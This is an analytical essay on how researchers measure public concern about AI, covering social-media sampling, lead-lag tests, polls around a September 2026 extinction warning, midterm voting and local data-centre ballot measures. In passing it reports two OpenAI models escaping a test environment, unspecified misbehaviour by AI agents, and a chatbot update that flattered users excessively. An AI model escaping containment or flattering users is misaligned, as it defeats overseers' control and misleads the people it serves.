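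Researchers can also estimate users' age, sex or location from their profiles and weight them to match the population, as pollsters do. There is good evidence that weighting can work on a very skewed sample. Before the 2012 presidential election, Wei Wang, David Rothschild and colleagues polled people on the Xbox network every day. Their respondents were 93% male and 65% under 30, compared with 47% and 19% of voters. The researchers divided the sample into thousands of small groups by traits such as age, sex, state, party and past vote, estimated support for Barack Obama in each, and averaged the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the electorate. The result was about as good as the leading forecasts.

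But the Xbox users had answered the same question and had stated their own age, sex and party. Researchers who study posts have to guess people's opinions and personal details, and they guess wrong fairly often. When Rauchfleisch and colleagues checked their guesses about users' countries against full profiles, about 83% matched. Most users had no identifiable occupation.

The people who post also change from day to day. Fernando Diaz and colleagues (2016) examined all Twitter activity during the 2012 campaign and found that the demographics of people tweeting about it shifted unpredictably, especially around big events. Weights that correct for demographics one week can therefore be wrong the next. Another group of researchers found that the tone of tweets containing the word "jobs" followed surveys of consumer confidence in 2008 and 2009. The match had vanished in later data, and after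 trying several ways to improve it, Frederick Conrad and colleagues (2019) concluded that the original result may have been a coincidence.

The most serious problem for measuring salience is that everyone in a collection of posts about AI cared enough to write one. Weighting can't fix this, because no group in the collection represents the people who don't care. Grant Blank, a sociologist at the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that Twitter users are not a random sample of any other population, and collecting more of their tweets doesn't change that. Researchers can avoid selecting only people who cared enough to post about AI by sampling people first and then looking at what they post, as Joseph and colleagues did, or by measuring AI's share of all posts, as in the study of r/teenagers.

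### What posts show that polls miss

Posts can reveal a problem before pollsters ask about it. Dai and colleagues found that posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, or becoming attached to it, began to rise in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4o. They showed that their method for monitoring such changes as they happen could have detected this one by October 2024. The public didn't widely debate the subject until April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users excessively.

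This seems to conflict with Joseph and colleagues' finding that people tweet about a subject after they have made up their minds, but the two studies concern different things. People post quickly about an experience, such as a chatbot that has become too friendly, but may take months to post an opinion on a public question. Dai and colleagues also stress that posts reflect what people think is "worth posting about". Posts about programming with ChatGPT became less common over the three years, probably because it had become routine or because programmers moved to other communities, so fewer posts about a subject can mean that it matters more.

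Posts also let researchers study small groups. A poll of 1,000 adults might include one or two illustrators, but Miyazaki and colleagues used posts to compare illustrators with lawyers and data scientists and to read the reasons they gave. Some posts contain arguments that pollsters might not think to list. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined millions of newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews with AI professionals, and identified three recurring disputes: whether engineers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from scale, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. Pollsters could use these disputes to write better questions.

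The small number of people who post most about AI are worth studying in their own right. They are part of what Converse would have called AI's issue public, which is hard to study through polls. Only about 180 voters in The Argument's poll put AI in their top two issues, too few to compare subgroups. On Reddit or X, researchers can find thousands of people who write about AI every week, read what they want done about it, and see which arguments they repeat.

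## Whether surges of attention change what the public worries about

The people who post most about AI are a small group, but occasionally one of their arguments reaches almost everyone. The surge of attention could make people worry about something they had never considered. It could also change few minds, or happen only because people were already worried. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers first check whether attention rises before or after concern does.

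### Testing which comes first

Researchers need two series covering the same months. One measures attention, such as the number of news stories or online searches about an issue. The other measures priority, such as the share of people who name the issue when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. They then fit this equation:

*P*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *P*ₜ₋₁ + *c* × *A*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

*P*ₜ is the share of people who name the issue in month *t*, *P*ₜ₋₁ is the share the month before, and *A*ₜ₋₁ is the attention the issue got the month before. The constant *a* sets the base level, *b* measures how much of the previous month's share carries over, *c* measures how much the previous month's attention adds, and *e*ₜ is the part of *P*ₜ that the equation doesn't predict.

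If *c* is above zero by more than chance would explain, attention helps to predict priority. The equation must include last month's priority because an issue that ranked high in May will usually rank high in June, regardless of the news. Without it, attention could look like a cause when it had only followed a worry that was already growing. Researchers then swap the two series to see whether priority also predicts later attention. Economists call this method a Granger test, after Clive Granger, who proposed it in 1969.

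Suppose, as an invented example, that *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.01, and that attention to AI is normally 10 on a scale of 0 to 100. If 1% of people name AI this month, the equation predicts 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.01 × 10, or 1%, next month too. If attention jumps to 100 for one month, the share rises to 1.9%, then falls to 1.7%, 1.6% and 1.5% once attention returns to normal. If attention stayed at 100, the share would climb towards 5.5%. So a single spike has much less effect than steady coverage, unless nearly all of one month's share carries over to the next.

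The test has two main weaknesses. First, a wave of layoffs could raise news coverage and then concern, and the results would wrongly suggest that the coverage raised concern. Second, monthly data can miss a real effect. If people react to news within days, attention and concern change in the same month, and the previous month's attention doesn't help predict concern.

### Searches and tweets on other issues

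Google Trends shows how often people search for a term, as a share of all searches, scaled so that the peak is 100. It covers far more people than any social platform, including those who never post. In *Where and When Can We Use Google Trends to Measure Issue Salience?* (2013), the political scientist Jonathan Mellon tested whether it could replace Gallup's question. He checked whether people who typed a term were looking for the issue, and whether searches and survey answers moved together. In the United States, searches met both criteria for fuel prices, the economy, immigration and terrorism. Researchers can't assume they would for other issues.

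Search data would be hard to use for measuring worry about AI. Most people who search for "AI" probably want a chatbot. Terms such as "AI risk" are closer to the subject, but few people search for them, so the figures are easily distorted. Google Trends shows searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumping on 5 June 2025, staying high until 1 August and dropping back the next day. Public interest rarely ends overnight, so automated searches or a change in Google's data may be a better explanation than a burst of worry. Mellon's second check would also be difficult, because Gallup's figure for technology has hardly moved, which leaves little change to compare with searches.

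Pablo Barberá, Andreu Casas, Jonathan Nagler and colleagues (2019) applied a lead-and-lag test to Congress in *Who Leads? Who Follows?* They collected tweets from 2013 and 2014 by members of Congress and several groups of the public, including a sample of ordinary American users, an "attentive public" who followed major news outlets, and supporters of each party. They used a program to sort the tweets into 100 topics and calculated the share of each group's daily tweets on each topic. They then fitted a version of the equation above in which every group's past attention could predict every other group's later attention.

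Legislators were more likely to follow the public's discussion of an issue than to lead it, even after the researchers accounted for news organisations' tweets. But they responded more to their own supporters than to the general public. A surge can therefore reach Congress through the most attentive people without most voters changing their priorities. The study measured what people tweeted about, which is a looser measure of their priorities than Gallup's.

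### The surge of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and warned that the companies' work could end in human extinction. The post had over 110 million views the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and more than 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September (Forlini, 2026).

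Others had given similar warnings to much smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Coxon's post with one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, and Coxon's drew about 25 times as many. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million views in two days.

Views are a poor measure of how many Americans saw a post, because one person can view it several times and many viewers live outside the United States. Only about 18% of American adults, or roughly 48 million people, ever use X. Lichtenberg's reference to "over 100 million accounts" treats each view as a different person. The Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, is a better guide to how far the story spread, even if some respondents exaggerated.

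The post was also only part of the surge. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon, and disclosures of misbehavior by AI agents drew wide coverage. In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development. Any effect on opinion in September could have come from several of these events.

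Lichtenberg reports that within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. This fits Barberá and colleagues' finding that legislators follow the people who pay attention, though one episode is weak evidence.

#### Why this warning spread

Lichtenberg attributes the difference in reach partly to opposition to data centres, which had grown since early 2026 and gave Coxon an audience that already distrusted the industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also describes a backlash that had until then centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres.

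The other explanation is an availability cascade, a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People who keep hearing a claim find it more plausible and repeat it, so others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence of whether Coxon was right.

Both could have happened, but they would show up differently in polls. If the audience was already unhappy with AI, concern should have risen before September. If the cascade created the concern, polls should show a jump in September, probably followed by a fall.

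### The same questions before and after

Some pollsters asked the same or nearly the same question on both sides of Coxon's post.

| Question | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36 (August) | 39 (17–20 September) | +3 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55 (March) | 53 (September) | −2 |
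| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov before, AP-NORC after) | 63 (July) | 64 (late September) | +1 |
| Computers or technology is the top problem (Gallup) | 1 (August) | 1 (September and October) | 0 |

The 3-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is the only sign of a jump, and with about 1,277 people in each survey, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 3.8 points. The third row compares results from different pollsters, so it can rule out only a large change. These results suggest that the surge moved general opinion about AI by a few points at most.

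Gallup's figure is the least sensitive of the four because its effective sample is only about 600 people. The share naming technology would have to rise from 1% to about 2.5% before the change clearly exceeded chance. Gallup also usually interviews in the first half of the month, so some of its September respondents may have answered before Coxon's post, which makes the October figure the cleaner test.

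#### How serious people think the risks are

In an Economist/YouGov poll on 18–21 September, ten days after the post, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). If the three groups are similar in size, that is about 42% overall, close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac that month they were very concerned about a threat to human survival.

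These party figures describe a single moment, so they can't show by themselves how much the surge changed opinion. The question The Economist and YouGov ask repeatedly about the pace of AI is a better guide. In the full results for 29 May to 1 June, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly (Economist/YouGov, 2026), so the 71% quoted for their May polling is a doubtful starting point for the series. In late July, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026).

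Republicans had begun to diverge from Democrats before September. They were 5 points less likely to say "too quickly" in the late May poll and 12 points less likely in July (56% and 68%). AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in late September. That last figure comes from a different pollster, but the gap had already widened by July, so Coxon's post and the arguments that followed can't explain all of the divergence.

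A change in who took part can also look like a change in opinion. The Economist/YouGov (2026) tables cover 1,401 registered voters for the September poll and 1,381 for the 2–5 October poll, which repeated the question on pace. The July poll and the 20–23 November poll, which asked about pace again, cover citizens whether or not they are registered. Registered voters are older and better educated than other citizens, so the fairest way to see whether a change lasted is to compare July with November, rather than July with September.

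#### Concern about extinction

The surge was mainly about extinction, so survey questions about AI in general may miss its effect. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from mid-September 2026 with those from 2023. The share of people concerned about this rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If liberals are between a quarter and a third of adults, the increase among them alone would raise the national figure by 5 or 6 points.

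Those readings are three years apart, and the surge came only in the last few days. A shift in the parties' positions could explain much of the difference between the readings. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI. Liberals who distrust him may have become more suspicious of a technology he promotes, without reading Coxon's post. If the post had frightened everyone who saw it, conservatives should also have become more concerned.

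The 30-point gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and the 43% who were concerned in YouGov's June 2025 poll is not good evidence that the surge raised concern. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could threaten* human survival, which is easier to agree to worry about. The two polls also used different kinds of samples.

The late May poll contains a better baseline. The Economist and YouGov asked whether everyone on earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. 22% agreed, 50% disagreed and 28% were not sure. Repeating that question would show whether the warnings changed people's beliefs as well as their stated level of worry. The 28% who were not sure are probably the easiest to persuade.

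### Concern was already rising

Several polls show that opinion had worsened well before Coxon resigned. In Gallup (2026), the share of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79%, and among adults under 30 it rose from 62% to 75%. Gallup and Bentley University had published the survey by July, and Semafor described it as a turn after two years of improving attitudes.

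Quinnipiac University (2026) found an even larger change on jobs. The share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life also rose over that period, but not afterwards. Someone who compared only spring 2025 with autumn 2026 would find a large increase in concern and might attribute it to Coxon, although all of it had happened by March 2026.

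The rise may have started even earlier. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who thought AI's effects on society would be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June 2025. No single warning in those months reached nearly as many people as Coxon's post, which is some evidence that concern can grow without a surge of attention.

This timing supports the view that the audience was already unhappy. According to Lichtenberg, three polling series found that opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. In the late May Economist/YouGov poll, 60% opposed a new data centre in their community and 24% supported it. People who disliked AI because of their electricity bills may have been quicker to believe and share a warning from someone who had worked inside the industry. None of this shows that these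 people began to worry about extinction in particular.

The midterm campaign makes September harder to interpret. Candidates were arguing about data centres, which may have kept AI in people's minds or led them to answer as their party would. The war with Iran and the cost of living also competed for attention, which matters most for Gallup's question because most people name only one problem. Britain, which had no midterm election, offers a rough comparison. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the same week's warnings, also reported growing worry. The American campaign can't explain that, although British concern could have been growing for other reasons.

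#### Interviewing the same people again

Pollsters could measure the effect of a surge more precisely by interviewing the same people before and after it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center has two rounds of answers from 1,241 people, both from before the surge. A third round would show who changed their minds, and whether people who had heard the warnings changed more than those who had not.

Returning to the same people also reduces sampling error, because differences between two samples no longer blur the result. If *p* is the share giving an answer, *n* the effective sample size and *r* the correlation between people's first and second answers, the margin of error for a change is roughly

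1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)/*n*)

After weighting, Annenberg's sample of 1,241 people is about as precise as a simple random sample of 740. With *p* = 0.4, two separate samples of that size would give a margin of error of about 5 points on the change between them. If the same people were surveyed twice and the correlation between their answers, *r*, were 0.64, as it was for Annenberg's question about AI's effect on the country, the margin would fall to about 3 points. The reduction would probably be smaller for a yes-or-no question, since the 0.64 comes from answers on a five-point scale.

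### What happened after the spring of 2023

The closest earlier parallel is the spring of 2023, when technology leaders called for a six-month pause, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about AI's dangers, and hundreds of scientists signed the CAIS statement. Surveys since then have asked, in the same wording, how concerned people are that AI will end the human race.

| Date | Concerned (%) | Respondents | Reported by |
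|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46 | 20,810 | YouGov |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46 | 1,000 | YouGov |
| 20 November 2023 | 43 | 1,989 | YouGov |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36 | 1,110 | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | 37 | about 1,100 | YouGov |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43 | 1,112 | YouGov |

The first poll took place after the call for a pause, so the table can't show how much the surge in attention raised concern. It does show concern falling 3 points by November 2023, barely more than chance would produce, and another 7 points by the end of 2024, about twice what chance would explain. The figure for the end of 2024 comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which also reports that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. Learning about AI may make people more worried, but worried people may also read more about it.

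Concern then rose by 6 points between March and June 2025. Chance alone could barely explain a rise that large, since YouGov gives each poll a margin of error of about 4 points. The rise suggests that the decline had ended more than a year before Coxon's post.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how people moved on from the topic and began using AI for work, school and planning children's parties. But general concern about AI in Pew's surveys has not faded since it jumped in 2023. People may need reminders to keep worrying about a danger they have never seen, while their general concern may last because they encounter AI every day.

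The same could happen after 2026, but in 2023 most people had barely used a chatbot, and data centres were not yet a political issue. People who worry about extinction now have other complaints about AI to keep the subject under discussion.

### When a crisis raises priority

Some events change Gallup's results within weeks. Hardly anyone named terrorism as the country's top problem before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but 46% named it that October. The share naming the coronavirus rose from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in April. The share naming war in the Middle East jumped once the war with Iran began. Each of these events did visible harm, and two disrupted daily life across the country.

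Ebola in 2014 is a closer comparison with AI. Only a handful of people in the United States had the disease, but it dominated the news that autumn, and about 5% of Americans named it as the top problem in October. Within a few months it had almost disappeared from Gallup's list. News of a frightening danger can raise the share of people who name it as the top problem even when few Americans have suffered from it, although the effect may not last.

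AI's figure didn't rise even that much. A true share of 5% in October 2026 would almost certainly have shown up in Gallup's sample, so the surge raised AI's priority less than the Ebola scare raised Ebola's. Reporters could name Ebola patients in American hospitals, while Coxon was warning about systems nobody had yet built. His warning also came when many people were already angry about prices and the government. Evidence from other issues supports Yank-Jacobs's view in The Argument that a crisis could change AI's ranking.

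## Votes, campaigns and other behaviour as evidence of priority

A few weeks after Gallup's October survey, the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave people worried about AI a chance to act on that worry. Behaviour is a harder test of priority than a survey answer because it uses up something limited, such as a vote, the time spent at a protest or the money given to a campaign. A survey respondent can call AI dangerous and then say the same of ten other things. But a voter has only one vote for each office, and someone who uses it to punish a candidate over AI can't also use it to punish the other candidate over prices.

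A vote for Congress forces people to weigh every issue at once, but the result rarely shows which issue mattered. A local ballot measure about a data centre isolates one subject, but people who are already in the polling booth give up nothing by voting on it, so the result shows which side they take but not how much they care.

### What voters told pollsters

The AP Voter Poll, the largest survey of midterm voters, covered about 80,000 people in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). About 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News), which leaves only about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

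Pollsters did ask about AI, but mostly about data centres, or about AI and data centres together. The table combines results from *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) with a figure from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), and one from NBC's October poll, reported in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

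| What pollsters asked about | Voters choosing AI or data centres (%) | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| What drove their vote | 1 | Cygnal, after the election |
| Most important issue in their vote | 3 | TrueDot, 29 October |
| Most important issue facing the country | 3 | NBC News, October |
| A "crucial" factor in their vote | 23 | NBC exit poll |
| "Crucial" | About 25 | AP Voter Poll |
| Candidates' positions influenced their vote, asked after a yes-or-no question | 33 | TrueDot |
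| A "crucial" or "major" factor | 56 | NBC exit poll |
| Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57 | TrueDot |

The two TrueDot figures on candidates' positions come from an experiment that split 1,952 registered voters into two random halves. The firm asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. The gap between 57% and 33% is about six times the most that chance would produce in halves of that size. Many people will say an issue had some influence on their vote if the question assumes that it did.

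OpenAI paid for the TrueDot poll, and a low ranking for data centres is in the company's interest. But NBC's poll also found 3%, so OpenAI's funding probably didn't distort that result.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called data centres a crucial or major factor, but larger shares said the same of government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). These five shares add up to 382%, so the average voter put nearly four of the five factors in the top two categories. Reason reported that a majority had called data centres "a top issue", but only 23% had chosen the top category.

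### Whether candidates' positions moved votes

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. That doesn't show that the issue won votes for Democrats, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres. According to Lundry, the CBS exit poll found that 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed.

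Party loyalty alone could make opponents of data centres more likely than other people to vote Democratic. Suppose that 36% of voters are Democrats, 36% are Republicans and 28% are independents. Everyone in a party votes for it, independents split evenly, and nobody votes on data centres. If each group opposed a local data centre at the rate CBS found, 56% of opponents would still vote Democratic, compared with 32% of everyone else.

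Republicans are the more informative group because most of them opposed a data centre in their area, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Their opposition rarely outweighed their party preference.

Some Democrats who campaigned against data centres won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans included opposition to data centres in their platforms. In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown beat Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". But 2026 was a good year for Democrats generally. In July, 42% of registered voters told Pew that they thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against President Trump. Many of these candidates might therefore have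 won without mentioning data centres.

Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats whose ads featured data centres tended to do worse than those whose ads didn't. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with less to distinguish them. Mills reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas who lost his seat, had become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Another possible explanation for the ad result is that Democrats in difficult races were more likely to try the subject.

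In Politico's *Poll* (2026), from late October, 47% said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who took a stand against data centres. Many of them must have been Democrats who would have supported that candidate anyway. The campaign group Climate Power published an exit poll that showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Voters can prefer a party on an issue without that issue deciding their vote, and Climate Power has an interest in the result.

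A randomised experiment would be a better test. Pollsters could show people pairs of invented candidates whose party, economic policies and AI policies vary at random, and measure how often a change in AI policy alone changes their choice.

#### Claims about superintelligence

Days before the midterms, Mousicos (2026) argued in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that fear of AI could influence the election. The evidence was a late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

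Those answers show that people dislike the idea of superintelligence, but not that they vote on it. Only 1% to 3% of voters in the November and late October polls put AI or data centres first, and Lundry's figures suggest that most of them were thinking about data centres. The main questions didn't separate superintelligence from data centres, so it could have swayed a few people, but the polls give no evidence that it decided many votes.

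An earlier forecast by Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, was more accurate. He told GZERO Media, in *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, that AI would be "background music", adding to worries about the economy without dominating the campaign.

### Voters without a party to choose

In *The American Voter* (1960), Converse and three colleagues argued that an issue can affect people's votes only if they have an opinion on it, care about it, and believe that one party is closer to their view than the other.

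Many people worried about AI do not meet the last condition. Daniller and colleagues report that in the July Pew survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 22% agreed with the Democrats and 23% with the Republicans. On abortion, only 24% agreed with neither party, while 42% agreed with the Democrats and 32% with the Republicans.

If the 6% of voters who put AI among their top two issues in The Argument's poll had divided in the same way, only about half (3% of all voters) would have had a party to support on AI. Many of those would already have been voting for it. Few votes would therefore have changed even if all 6% had been willing to vote based on AI.

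Some of the 51% probably chose "neither" because they didn't know what either party proposed. Voters can pick the party they disagree with less, but a worried voter in July would have had trouble learning which party that was. Republicans were split between supporting Trump's plans and worrying about electricity bills, and GZERO Media found that Democrats had not settled on a strategy either.

Because voters had no clear choice on AI, the election results understate how much some of them care. But that can't explain why so few people named AI as their top issue, since they could name it without having a party to vote for.

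### Testing which messages make people act

Campaigners can also try to measure which AI risks would move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, published in November 2025, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to learn which would make people most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction.

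The survey used best-worst scaling, and each person judged 15 sets of four messages chosen at random. Each message therefore came up about three times per person (15 × 4/18), or roughly 3,500 times in total.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, which suggests that subject mattered more than phrasing. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

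In the paper's results, extinction ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second from the bottom in some other groups, although the abstract describes it as the weakest "across all demographics".

The test also has more basic limits:

- It measured what people chose on a screen. Nobody signed a petition or contacted anyone, and in the researchers' focus groups people who cared about jobs rarely connected their own job with political action.
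- Because the scores are relative, the strongest message might still move hardly anyone, and the weakest might move some.
- Three sentences can't represent everything that someone might say about extinction. The average for mental health fell sharply because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist, so a single bad sentence can sink a theme.
- The respondents came from opt-in panels in October 2025, almost a year before Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made extinction a leading news story.

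Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, so they have a reason to find out what works. They recommend talking about jobs and children although they take extinction seriously themselves, so the result does not favour their own concerns. It also matches the polls, in which job loss is the most common fear.

The paper also uses online searches as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the CAIS statement and the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Searching takes little effort, but people do it unprompted, and news of this death prompted more interest in regulation than the extinction warnings had.

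### What congressional staff expected

Politicians act on what they think voters want, and their staff help form that impression. In April 2026, Punchbowl News, an outlet that covers Congress, asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. The table shows some of their answers.

| Issue | All staff (%) | Democratic staff (%) | Republican staff (%) |
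|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and the cost of living | 93 | 94 | 93 |
| The economy | 74 | 68 | 80 |
| Healthcare | 37 | 55 | 20 |
| Energy | 14 | 8 | 19 |
| AI and data centres | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Voting rights and protecting democracy | 5 | 7 | 4 |

The 6% is the share of staff who expected AI to be one of voters' top three issues, not an estimate of how many voters would choose it. The staff were right that AI would not be voters' top issue, and the parties agreed on this more than on healthcare or energy.

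But the staff underestimated how important democracy would be to voters. Only 5% expected it to be among the top three issues, and about 3 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll later named it as the single most important one. Staff opinion is a better guide to what Congress believed in April than to what voters cared about. Opposition to data centres was also still growing at the time. Politico found that the share of Americans who opposed having one within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

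In a study published in 2019, the political scientists Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they often misjudged opinion in their own districts and states. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors. If the same is true of AI, the groups that lobby Congress about it may influence what staff think the public wants, as well as their own views on policy.

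### Local votes against data centres

The clearest action voters took in November was to reject data centres. Lundry tracked 47 local measures in ten states, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. Mills reports 40 wins out of 41, as counted by the election website Ballotpedia. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, also counts 41 measures, including 21 in Ohio. The totals differ because the trackers defined data-centre measures differently.

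These places aren't representative of the country. More than 100 million Americans usually vote in midterms, so 260,000 votes is well under 1% of the total. Many of the measures were on the ballot because residents had already organised against a project. Some communities also appear more than once, such as Wilmington, Ohio, which accounts for four of the 47 because residents challenged four rezonings.

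National polls show that the opposition extends beyond such places. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 7 in 10 Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area in May 2026, and 48% were strongly opposed. Opposition in Annenberg's surveys rose from 49% in the winter to 61% in the summer, according to PBS News. In a poll described in CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026), few people said they knew a lot about data centres, so some of these answers may be easy to change.

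#### How much of this is about AI risk

People who oppose data centres mostly give reasons that would apply to any large building that uses a lot of power. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills, 15% strain on the grid, 13% water use and 15% harms from AI. The first three together drew more than three times as many people as AI harms. The 15% who chose AI harms must also include people thinking of job loss or misuse, so the share thinking of extinction is smaller. Trapnell also mentions voters' complaints about land and noise.

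Lundry describes a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters that also helps separate people's reasons for opposing data centres. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. A dangerous AI system would be just as dangerous if it ran on computers in another state, so people who objected to data centres because they feared extinction should object to them everywhere. The extra 25 points of opposition in people's own towns must therefore come mostly from local effects.

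The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that support rose by a net 31 points when voters learned that modern data centres recycle water. Surveys that give people one favourable fact and no counterargument usually exaggerate how much opinion would move in a real campaign. Still, the result would be surprising if most opponents objected to AI itself.

General distrust of AI probably contributes to opposition to data centres. In a discussion reported by Mills, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Focus-group participants called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes data centres as "a convenient proxy" for wider debates about technology companies and inequality. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening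 had affected their vote, compared with 23% who said the same of the facilities themselves.

Local measures are good evidence that people will act against a visible part of the AI industry, but weak evidence that they will act to prevent AI from escaping control.

### Petitions, protests and money

Far fewer people have signed petitions about advanced AI than tell pollsters they are worried. The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause drew more than 30,000 signatures. Its October 2025 statement against building superintelligence had more than 100,000 by the end of that year. Even if all the statement's signatories were American adults, they would make up about 0.04% of American adults, and signing takes only a minute.

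Protests about AI risk have been much smaller than the largest political protests. In June 2025, a demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office by PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, drew several dozen people. Organisers of the "No Kings" protests against President Trump that October estimated a turnout of about 7 million. The warnings of September 2026 may have brought more people out to AI protests, but the gap in 2025 was enormous.

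Letters to Congress are hard to count because each office handles its own mail. A large number might also reflect an organised campaign in which people send a prepared message with a few clicks.

The largest sums have come from the industry. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others, had raised $125 million when GZERO Media described it, and the industry's total for the midterms was about $150 million. The fund spent over $1 million on negative ads against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a bill to regulate AI. Such donations show how much a few wealthy people and companies care, but to learn about the public, researchers would need to count small donors who give because of AI.

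Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that the AI industry's political funds struggled to turn their spending into victories.

### How small groups can shape policy

A politician can lose votes by supporting a policy that most voters favour. Suppose 70% of voters want stricter rules for AI, but only 1 in 100 of them would change their vote over it. The other 30% oppose stricter rules, and 1 in 20 of them would change their vote. A candidate who supports the rules could gain up to 0.7% of voters and lose up to 1.5%. In a close race, the smaller, more committed side matters more. This is why politicians pay attention to such committed groups, which Converse called issue publics.

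Small groups also matter more when few people take part. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, 53% of 627 voters approved zoning rules that gave the township a say over a planned data centre. If about 20 people had changed sides, the rules would have failed. In Wilmington, after residents gathered enough signatures to put the rezonings on the ballot, the developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, before any vote.

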